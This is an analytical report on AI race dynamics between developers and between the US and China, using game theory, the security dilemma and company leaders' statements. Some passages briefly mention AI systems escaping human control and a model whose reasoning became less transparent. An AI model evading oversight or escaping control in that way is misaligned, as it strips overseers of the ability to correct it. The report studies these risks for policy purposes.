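# AI race dynamics: whether developers and governments can deny racing and still race, and what this means for coordination

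## What turns competition into a race?

An AI race is a contest between companies or states to build more capable AI. Each party's best speed depends on how fast it expects its rivals to go, because each wants to be first, or at least not second. The term covers two overlapping contests. Frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train AI models at or near the best current level of capability, compete with one another for customers, researchers and investment. The United States and China compete for economic and military advantage, largely through those companies and their Chinese counterparts. The White House has openly adopted the word "race", titling its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race".

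The definition does not require a developer to want a race. A company can sincerely wish that everybody would go slower and still set its own speed by what its competitors have just released. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe one obstacle to slowing down, which is that each firm may reason that a rival will press ahead if it does.

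A rough test of whether a party is racing is whether it would change its pace if its rival stopped. If it would carry on exactly as before, for its customers or for the science, the two are only moving in the same direction at the same time. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) draws this distinction for arms races, separating competition that is "genuinely reciprocal" from mere "parallel modernization". The test is hard to apply because rivals seldom stop.

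### Commerce, prizes and arms

In ordinary commercial competition, coming second is a minor setback. If one bakery sells a new loaf first, the bakery across the road loses some custom for a few weeks and then copies the loaf. Much of the AI business looks like this. *AI and Arms Races*, published by CEPA, a think tank on European policy, treats profit as the leading companies' motive, and revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of their success.

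The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real* and reject the word "race" altogether because, they argue, AI development has no finish line. Developers swap places on the leaderboards from month to month, and knowledge leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model (one that spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers), and kept quiet about its methods. Competitors could tell from the release alone that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

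This is a good objection to the Action Plan, which compares AI with the race to the Moon. It is weaker against the definition used here, which requires only that one party's speed changes the best course for the others, so a race needs no finish line. The same article describes competitors redirecting their work after o1, and Meta reportedly setting up "war rooms" to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after R1. A four-month lead can still be worth pursuing if that is long enough to attract customers and investors.

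A race for a first-mover prize is harsher. In a patent race, the textbook case, the first firm to file gets a monopoly and a firm that files a week later gets nothing, however good its work. Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in the later models, firms watch each other's progress and respond to it, so a firm that is behind may overtake the leader or give up.

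The prize in AI, if there is one, would be a decisive advantage. Once AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), a small lead might widen rather than shrink. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites writers who think that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world. Among the doubters it cites, the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead. Arbel and Tokson add that self-improvement would have to bring exponential returns, and that limits on chips, factories and electricity would probably prevent this. Nobody can settle the question by observation beforehand, so in the meantime the parties act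 on how large they imagine the prize to be.

The term "arms race" has a stricter meaning than its use in most headlines suggests. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) borrows a definition from Michael Wallace, who required abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and growth in an arms race above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25. As evidence against an AI arms race, Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That figure is now old, and it measures the level of spending rather than the growth rate that Wallace's definition requires. Scharre's other objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology more like electricity than a missile, has held up better. According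 to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it could include one in military applications. Many prefer the term "technology race", which combines features of a nuclear rivalry and a patent race.

Frontier AI shares features with each of these cases. Several companies sit close together, as in commerce, the possible decisive advantage resembles a patent, and two leading states watch each other as great powers do. None of the older cases exactly matches the shared hazard of AI, a disaster that would harm all parties, whoever caused it. Rendall and his co-authors count being overtaken and triggering a war as familiar dangers of arms races, and losing control of the technology itself as the new one. A nuclear arms race can also ruin both sides, but only if somebody launches the missiles, whereas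 an AI system that escaped control could do so without anyone deciding to use it. Fudenberg and Koh include this shared hazard in their model of two competing firms, where a disaster permanently ends the profits of both, including the firm that lagged behind. An earlier model, *Racing to the precipice* (2013), has teams skimping on safety to finish first.

### Three games

The rest of this report uses three terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A *payoff* is how good an outcome is for one party, counting everything that party cares about. A *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the party expects the others to do. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each party's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no party gains by changing only its own choice.

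*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would both rather sit together than alone. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would have preferred the other shop. The theory identifies these stable outcomes but doesn't predict which one the friends will reach.

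Three small games come up again and again in arguments about AI.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. For example, two shops on the same street might both close on Sundays. Each owner would gain customers by opening if the other shop stayed closed, and would avoid losing customers by opening if the other shop opened. So both open, share the same weekly trade as before, and pay staff for an extra day.

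In the *assurance game*, each side prefers to show restraint if the other does. For example, two friends plan to go running at six in the morning. Each would rather run together than stay in bed, but would much rather stay in bed than wait alone in a dark park. If both turn up, neither regrets it, but if each doubts the other, both stay in bed, which is a reasonable choice given what they expect.

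*Chicken* has different payoffs. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each wants to cross first, but a crash is far worse than waiting. A driver who is certain the other won't stop does best to stop, so both have a reason to look as though they won't stop.

| Game | Best response if the other holds back | Best response if the other presses on | Worst outcome for a player |
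|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Press on | Press on | Holding back alone |
| Assurance game | Hold back | Press on | Holding back alone |
| Chicken | Press on | Hold back | Both press on |

Cooperation is often hard in an assurance game, even though every player likes the cooperative outcome best. The political scientist Robert Jervis discusses the game under its older name, the stag hunt, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag together, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter might still leave because he misunderstands the situation, acts on impulse, or suspects that one of the others is unreliable. If he voices that suspicion, the others become more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too.

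Competitors can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memo that ranks the possible outcomes of railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo recommends building, but it covers only the cases in which Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone or both build, and omits the case in which neither does.

Researchers disagree about which of these games frontier AI resembles. The scenarios in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, present capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also models the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. Its formula for a country's security starts with the country's own AI capability and subtracts the rival's capability multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. The formula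 has no term for a disaster that would hit both countries, and the prisoner's dilemma follows almost immediately from that omission. The paper justifies the omission by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman include the shared disaster and get an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. The disagreement is therefore about how bad and how likely the parties think a shared disaster would be, compared with losing.

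### The security dilemma

Jervis's article is best known for explaining how states that want only to be left alone can end up arming against each other. In his account, the security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. People within a country can usually protect themselves without endangering others, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Britain between the world wars needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid coasts and cut off trade. British leaders could sincerely assure Japan that nobody wanted it to be insecure, but the navy would still be able to threaten it.

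Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. In the world he calls "doubly dangerous", attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike, so peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reasons to strike first. Peaceful states can protect themselves without frightening anyone if defence has the advantage and looks different from offence.

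Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. The same model can help to defend a computer network or to break into one, and Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that its capabilities are hard to measure. Whether AI favours attack is unsettled. Some analysts fear new biological weapons, or systems that could find an enemy's submarines. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* observes that cheap drones have made massed armoured assaults ruinously expensive in Ukraine, which arguably suggests that AI favours defence.

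Talk of a race can also worsen the dilemma. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated such talk and an actual race as separate sources of risk. Arbel and Tokson worry that the talk creates a real race, as one country invests because it believes a race exists and the other takes the investment as proof.

Knowing about the security dilemma does not tell leaders whether a rival is insecure or aggressive, and they have made mistakes in both directions. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was sure of his own side's peaceful purpose and took objections to the NATO treaty as a sign of guilt. He told a senator that any nation which saw the treaty as a threat should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". British leaders made the opposite error in the 1930s by treating Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

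### Motive, fear of losing and belief

Discussions of racing often conflate why a developer or government builds AI, what it would lose if a rival were first, and what it believes the rival will do. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.

Motive, the factor people usually discuss, affects the contest only insofar as it changes payoffs. Jervis gives the example of France in 1799, whose government wanted only to keep what it had but believed that this required an offensive. It made no difference to France's neighbours whether its army attacked out of greed or fear. Motives can also change payoffs in an unexpected direction. A developer that wants only to cure diseases loses little if a careful rival finds the cures first, but if it thinks the rival is reckless, the same good motive gives it more reason to hurry.

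Fear of losing can divide people who share a motive. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, both camps wanted the country safe from the Soviet Union. Opponents thought the United States could survive being second for a while. Advocates answered that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the security dilemma is this fear of what a side will suffer if it holds back and its rival doesn't. The fear also affects timing, because a party that can't tolerate being second must guess what its rival will do instead of waiting to see.

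In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best response whatever the rival does, so a country's guess about whether its rival will race doesn't matter. In an assurance game, the guess determines the choice, because racing is the best response only if the rival races too. Rendall and his co-authors judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, and if the two countries are in an assurance game, then an American sprint would rest on a mistaken belief about China and might well lead China to race.

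## What do AI developers say when they deny that they are racing?

Few AI companies deny that they compete. Leaders who deny racing usually mean something narrower. Some deny that the contest has a finish line, while others deny that they want to win it, want to hurry, or are free to choose their own speed. A leader can sincerely deny any one of these and still concede everything else about the race, and leaders often do both within a page or two.

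### The finish line

On 6 November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind, announced a new team to work on superintelligence. In the announcement, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that Microsoft AI rejects "narratives about a race to AGI". He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can match human performance at all tasks. He described the work instead as part of a wider human effort to improve people's lives.

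He explained his view in interviews the following month. On the Moonshots podcast, he argued that talk of an "AGI race" falsely suggests a winner-take-all finish line, according to TelecomLive's *'I think there's no winning of AGI,' says Microsoft AI Chief*. Inshorts' *AGI is not a race, no medals for 1st, 2nd, 3rd* quotes him as saying that a race implies "medals for one, two and three, but not five, six and seven". His underlying reason, according to a summary of the podcast, *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), is that technology spreads everywhere at the same time.

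This is a serious argument if AI capabilities really do spread that quickly. One of Suleyman's main examples is medicine, where he reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 percent of the New England Journal of Medicine's case challenges, while human doctors solve about 20 percent at most. If another company matched that result six months later, no patient would be worse off, and Microsoft's system would be just as useful. Suleyman also wants systems that stick to particular domains and have limited autonomy. A diagnostic tool can't give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, so if superintelligence arrived as a collection of such tools, there might never be a winner.

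But Suleyman denies only that there is a finish line. In the same post he says he wants the team to be the world's best place to research and build AI, "bar none". He acknowledges that hard decisions come amid "immense competitive pressure", and he describes a collective action problem in which less safe versions of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. A company with that problem has to watch its rivals' speed, whether or not there is a prize for coming first.

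Reporters treated Microsoft's announcement as a competitive move. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented it as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in an "expensive and crowded race". Fortune (2025) described the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of rivals like OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft's goal is closer to those of some other companies. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, also wants a superintelligence that people can control, and Anthropic has a team researching how to control one.

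Eleven days after the announcement, Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* (2025) reported that Suleyman had called superintelligence an "anti-goal" on a podcast. This seems to contradict the announcement, though he may have meant only the unbounded, highly autonomous kind that his post also rejects. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) reported a firmer promise from a December interview, in which he said Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us". He thought this position was new in the industry. The promise would oblige Microsoft to stop if its own system became dangerous, whatever its rivals were doing, but would not limit how fast it could go before then.

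OpenAI's leaders have published a denial that sounds like Suleyman's but means something different. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. They wrote that they want competition to leave room for many successful companies, and they rejected the idea that one company "should emerge as the sole winner". Suleyman claims that nobody can win, whereas Altman and Brockman claim that nobody should, which they could believe while still thinking that somebody could win.

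Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. On this view, rivalry protects against a sole winner, and a company that dropped out would weaken that protection. They therefore write, in the same paragraph in which they reject the race, that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while working together on common standards.

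### The wish to win

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and now chair of Google DeepMind, agrees that there is a race but disputes what winning it means. In July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called the race "extremely intense" and both commercial and geopolitical. In Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a journalist asked him what it would take to win, and he answered that winning means helping humanity to "steward AGI into the world safely and securely".

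James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, made the same point in September 2026. He said that Google wants to join only one AI race, the race to get the technology right, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story. He repeated the phrase in later remarks collected in The Free Press Journal's *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*.

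This makes sense. If a badly controlled AGI would be a disaster for everyone, the company that builds it first gains nothing, and if AGI turns out well, it may not matter much who built it. A developer that would be content to see a careful rival finish first has less reason to rush. But in these remarks neither man named a rival whose success would satisfy Google, or said who should do the stewarding. Developers can also compete over getting it right. The Chinese account describes an essay by two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, published as Google was launching an institute to study the effects of AGI. They criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning, and warned that competitive pressure may weaken companies' incentive to improve transparency.

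OpenAI once described a rival whose success it would accept. In its 2018 charter, the company worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. It added that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. In a later post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI described the clause as a promise to assist other organisations "instead of racing with them". The company presented both the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to align its incentives with a good outcome.

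This is the most concrete of the denials, because it commits the company to a specific act under conditions that outsiders could at least argue about. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and it would have a strong incentive to decide that the rival was not. The promise also applies only once a rival is close to building AGI. In the next section of the charter, OpenAI wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Together, the two passages amount to a plan to compete hard until that point and then perhaps stop.

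By 2026 the last stage looked close. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, puts the chance of a minimal form of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent, as 凤凰网 reports. Hassabis told Mint that he expects AGI within two to three years. Both forecasts are close to the charter's trigger, although they cover the whole field rather than one project, and DeepMind defines AGI differently from OpenAI. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman declared that the AGI era had begun.

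OpenAI has stopped repeating the promise. On 26 April 2026 Altman published a new statement, *Our principles* (2026), which has no such clause. He wrote that he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment to step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, so it isn't clear whether the company regards the promise as withdrawn. In the new statement Altman committed to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't mention the clause.

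Altman disclaimed the wish to win in a blog post that April, which PC Gamer reported. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", and he used it to explain the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. Euronews reports that his remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. However, a company that fears another's sole victory has a good reason to keep up with the leader. It may only want to prevent that victory, but for most of the race it will need to move about as fast as a company that is trying to win.

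### The wish to hurry

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has worded his denial more carefully than most. Anthropic calls its strategy the "race to the top", by which it means competing successfully while leading rivals to copy safer practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei denied that this amounts to "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Anthropic instead tries to prove by its conduct that a company can act responsibly, and it counts on the preferences of customers and job candidates to push rivals to do the same.

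Amodei starts from the premise that more than one organisation can build powerful AI. He thinks the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they will hold a model back, so he rejects the view that the odds are fixed. If he is right, a careful company that refuses to take part doesn't prevent the technology from being built, and only gives up its influence over how other companies build it.

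Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had called this a middle way. In his view, a refusal to build AI would cost people the good it could do, or would leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but excessive speed would be reckless. The same essay also called for slower development, which he would hardly have done if he only wanted to be first.

Amodei acknowledges a difficulty with the race to the top. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, which can pull the others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that it still works from behind, though less powerfully. He says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and has also made many mistakes.

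Amodei's denial is much weaker when he discusses authoritarian states. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that such states must not build AI first. Wanting not to be second is enough to make a race. It isn't quite the same as wanting to hurry, because one can also stay ahead by holding a rival back, and Amodei wants to keep American export controls while seeking safety agreements with China. In September he likewise argued that coordinated pacing would gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

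Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that Anthropic is "racing to superintelligence in order to also race to the top", and so leads others to do both. He doubts that the practices rivals copy are safe enough to justify the extra speed, because he considers Anthropic's version of the top "woefully inadequate". Amodei grants that the strategy works from second place, so Anthropic could let somebody else lead and keep at least part of its influence.

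Mowshowitz says that Amodei admits the first of these points, which overstates what Amodei has said. Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field, but he has not said that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. The criticism still exposes a gap in his argument. The case for staying in front depends on whether the influence over safety that Anthropic would lose by falling to second place outweighs the speed it adds by leading, and Amodei estimates neither. He says that the company's record validates the strategy, while Mowshowitz considers that record mixed because Anthropic has sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes hasn't.

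Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, made the charge more bluntly. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, he announced that he was leaving the industry. According to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he reportedly feared that Anthropic and its competitors were "racing to build systems they won't be able to control".

Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, a question he credits to the blogger Scott Alexander. The answer would help to show how much of Anthropic's speed is due to its rivals. Of Amodei's three reasons against a pause, only his fear of authoritarian states would disappear if everybody stopped. The other two, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, would remain. Anthropic would presumably slow down if the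 others did, since Amodei is asking for that, but it might not stop. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if everyone joined. If so, Anthropic would be building powerful AI partly for reasons of its own, which would remain if the race ended.

Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. Mowshowitz complains that he sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice this and then stop.

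### The freedom to slow down

Some leaders, including Hassabis, acknowledge the race and its dangers but do not accept responsibility for its speed. In February 2025 he told Axios, in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. In June 2026, at an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) co-hosted, he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom among the top AI labs. A month later he wrote that "we are locked in" a race, and that the field and wider society were not giving themselves the time and space to get the next step right.

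Saying that a company is locked into racing is a stronger claim than saying it is under pressure to race. The best argument for the stronger claim is that a company that slows down alone may lose researchers and revenue, and with them its influence over how the industry behaves, while its rivals carry on and the danger hardly falls. Hassabis credits the competition with rapid progress and with bringing the benefits sooner. But he has consistently asked for outside help with the pace, and he endorsed the direction of Amodei's September proposal while saying that the details needed work.

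Altman emphasized choice more in his response to the same proposal. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote in posts reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He acknowledged that pacing means deliberately going slower than a company otherwise might, and said that developers didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting to reassure the public.

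By the end of November he and Brockman were stressing the competitive disadvantage of caution. They wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. The two positions are consistent if a company can still be cautious but loses ground to competitors when it is. OpenAI's pause, like the revenue that Amodei says Anthropic gave up, suggests that "locked in" is too strong and that leading companies have at least some room to slow down. Outsiders can't tell from these statements how much room they have, because each company is describing its own sacrifice.

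Altman and Brockman want shared safety standards so that more cautious developers do not fall behind. As a first step, OpenAI decided to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, although it considers the figures competitively sensitive. Rivals can use those figures to judge how fast OpenAI is moving without trusting its explanation of its motives.

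## Does denying the motive change the situation?

OpenAI's perplexity figures don't show a rival why the company is moving so fast. The reason matters because it affects what OpenAI would do if the rival slowed down. If two companies no longer want to win, both can accept stopping, which neither could while it still wanted to win. But each will stop only if it believes the other no longer wants to win, or if it no longer fears coming second.

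### Two developers, three cases

In a simple example with invented numbers, two equally capable developers each choose whether to pause or continue. A developer gains *w* if it leads alone and loses *l* if its rival leads alone. Continuing also creates a hazard for both developers, even if one has paused. The expected harm to each is *d* if one continues and *D* if both do. If both continue, each is equally likely to come first or second.

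The hazard stays at *d* = 2 and *D* = 4. Only the values of winning and losing change.

| Case | Both pause | Continue alone | Pause alone | Both continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0 | *w* − *d* | −*l* − *d* | (*w* − *l*)/2 − *D* | |
| *w* = 4, *l* = 6 | 0 | 2 | −8 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *w* = 0, *l* = 6 | 0 | −2 | −8 | −7 | Assurance game |
| *w* = 0, *l* = 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −5 | Pausing is always best |

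When *w* is 4 and *l* is 6, both developers want to win and fear losing. If its rival pauses, a developer gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If its rival continues, it gets −5 by continuing and −8 by pausing. So each developer continues whatever it expects the other to do, and each gets −5, though each would get 0 if both paused.

Now suppose that both developers sincerely stop caring about winning but still fear losing as much as before. Leading alone is now worth −2, because the leader gains nothing and still bears the hazard. If the rival pauses, a developer does best to pause too. But if the rival continues, pausing brings −8 and continuing brings −7, so racing remains an equilibrium. Both developers could therefore truthfully deny wanting to win and still race.

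If the cost of losing then falls from 6 to 2, the race ends. A developer whose rival continues gets −4 by pausing and −5 by continuing too. It would rather be second than add to the hazard, so it can decide to pause without knowing what the rival will do.

The fear of losing, *l*, affects a developer's choice only when its rival continues. If the rival pauses, continuing is the better choice only if the wish to win, *w*, is greater than *d*. If the rival continues, continuing is the better choice if *w* + *l* is greater than 2(*D* − *d*), which is 4 here. The two motives count equally in that case, and a fear of 6 is enough by itself.

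All this assumes that both developers have lost the wish to win. If only one has, both still race. The one that wants to win continues whatever the other does, so the other does best to continue too. An observer couldn't tell from their speed which company had told the truth about its motive.

### How much doubt is too much?

In the assurance game, a developer's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival continuing. With *w* = 0 and *l* = 6, pausing has an expected payoff of −8*p*. Continuing yields −2 if the rival pauses and −7 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is −2 − 5*p*. Continuing is therefore better only if *p* is above two thirds.

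A developer that thinks its rival is as likely to continue as to pause should still pause. Pausing loses it 1 if the rival continues (−8 instead of −7), while continuing loses it 2 if the rival pauses (−2 instead of 0). The more a developer fears losing, the lower the chance of its rival continuing at which it will continue too. With *l* = 8, it continues if it thinks that chance is above one half, and with *l* = 5, only if it thinks the chance is above four fifths.

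A lot therefore depends on how bad it would be to come second. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives reasons to think second place is tolerable. Chinese developers have released models within a few percent of the American frontier, at about a tenth of the price. If a laggard can catch up that cheaply, a country may gain more by using AI well across its economy than by building the best model.

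Many people in Silicon Valley fear something much worse, that whoever first builds superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the idea to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cheap copies of today's models don't rule this out, because nobody has built superintelligence yet. A developer that expects the first builder to gain such an advantage has a very large *l*, so giving up the wish to win will do little to slow it down.

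### Why rivals may not believe a denial

Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds nobody and it can't be checked. Cheap talk works well when both parties want to coordinate. If two cyclists meet on a narrow path and one shouts "left!", the other can safely believe it, because neither gains from a collision.

AI developers don't have this advantage, because each one gains if the other pauses, whatever it plans to do itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that intends to continue gets 2 if its rival pauses and −5 if its rival continues, so it has a strong reason to deny that it is racing. A developer that doesn't want to win but has decided to continue out of fear gets −2 if its rival pauses and −7 if its rival continues. It too would like its rival to expect a pause, so it has an incentive to mislead its rival about its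 plans even if it is honest about its motive.

Actions may persuade when words don't. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) set out a theory in which trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied it to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure other countries at the end of the Cold War.

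Kydd's emphasis on risk is important because a gesture that is merely expensive may not show that a developer is sincere. Suppose that a developer could convince its rival to pause by giving a large sum to safety research. A sincere developer, with no wish to win, would then pause too, raising its payoff from −7 to 0. An ambitious one would continue alone, raising its payoff from −5 to 2. Both gain 7, so the ambitious developer would be willing to give any sum that the sincere one would.

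A risky commitment can separate the two kinds of developer. Suppose instead that a developer irreversibly commits to a pause before it knows whether its rival will follow. It gets 0 if the rival follows and −8 if the rival continues. Suppose also that without this commitment both would have continued, which gives −7 to a developer with no wish to win and −5 to an ambitious one. The developer with no wish to win then commits if the chance that the rival continues is below seven eighths, while the ambitious developer commits only if that chance is below five eighths. Pausing first is good evidence of sincerity when the chance is between those two figures. When it is lower, both kinds of developer would pause, so pausing is not evidence of motive, though it still slows development.

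Scholars of international relations disagree about how often rivals can find a signal like this. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), some argue that states must assume the worst about each other, which would make the security dilemma inescapable. Others think a peaceful state should always be able to find a step that gives up enough to be convincing but is still safe enough to risk. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, and the published version, *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, reports strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts. This is encouraging, but participants in an experiment lose little if they misjudge a stranger, while a developer that expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage may think the same mistake is too dangerous to risk.

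A statement of intent can sometimes be credible if other people act on it at their own expense. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* analyses two leaders who have agreed to cooperate but could still back out. If competing firms make expensive changes because they expect cooperation, leaders who want to cooperate can reveal this just by saying so, probably because a leader who intended to back out would not want to cause those losses. Something similar could happen in AI. If a developer announced that its next model would be a year late, and large customers responded by signing contracts elsewhere, the developer would already have lost business. A general statement that AI is not a race doesn't lead customers to change anything.

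### How talk of a race can start one

A false belief about a race can also come true. Sociologists call this effect the Thomas theorem, after W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas, who held that if people treat a situation as real, it has real consequences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a sound bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. The paper criticizes many scenarios of AI catastrophe for leaving out such effects, even though people will respond to AI as they interpret it.

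The same thing can happen in the assurance game. Suppose that both developers have *w* = 0 and *l* = 6, and each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other will continue, so both pause. After a run of alarming speeches, each thinks the chance is 80 percent. Pausing now has an expected payoff of −6.4 and continuing has one of −6, so both continue, even though neither has become more ambitious and AI is no more dangerous than before. Each will then see the other continue and conclude that the speeches were right.

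Modellers of AI races have made this argument. *To Regulate or Not* cites the Thomas theorem in its abstract and warns that belief in a race for supremacy can make the race real and lead the participants to neglect safety. The danger is greatest in an assurance game, because a higher estimate of *p* changes nothing in the other two cases.

But race talk can also raise the fear of losing. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, who warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". Anyone who comes to believe this has a larger *l*. In the example, raising *l* from 2 to 6 would turn a situation where both developers pause into one where they might race.

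Katja Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast may not be in developers' interest even if they are selfish. She compares them to chess champions who play chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. If she is right, developers may be racing because they have misjudged their own payoffs, and someone could slow them down by correcting that mistake, without first persuading them to trust each other.

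The best evidence that race talk has affected real decisions concerns the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies have spent years promoting the idea of a race with China, partly to win contracts and avoid regulation. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it showed that the race was very competitive and that President Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In Shanghai the following summer, the American researcher Samm Sacks heard a Chinese participant say that the AI Action Plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

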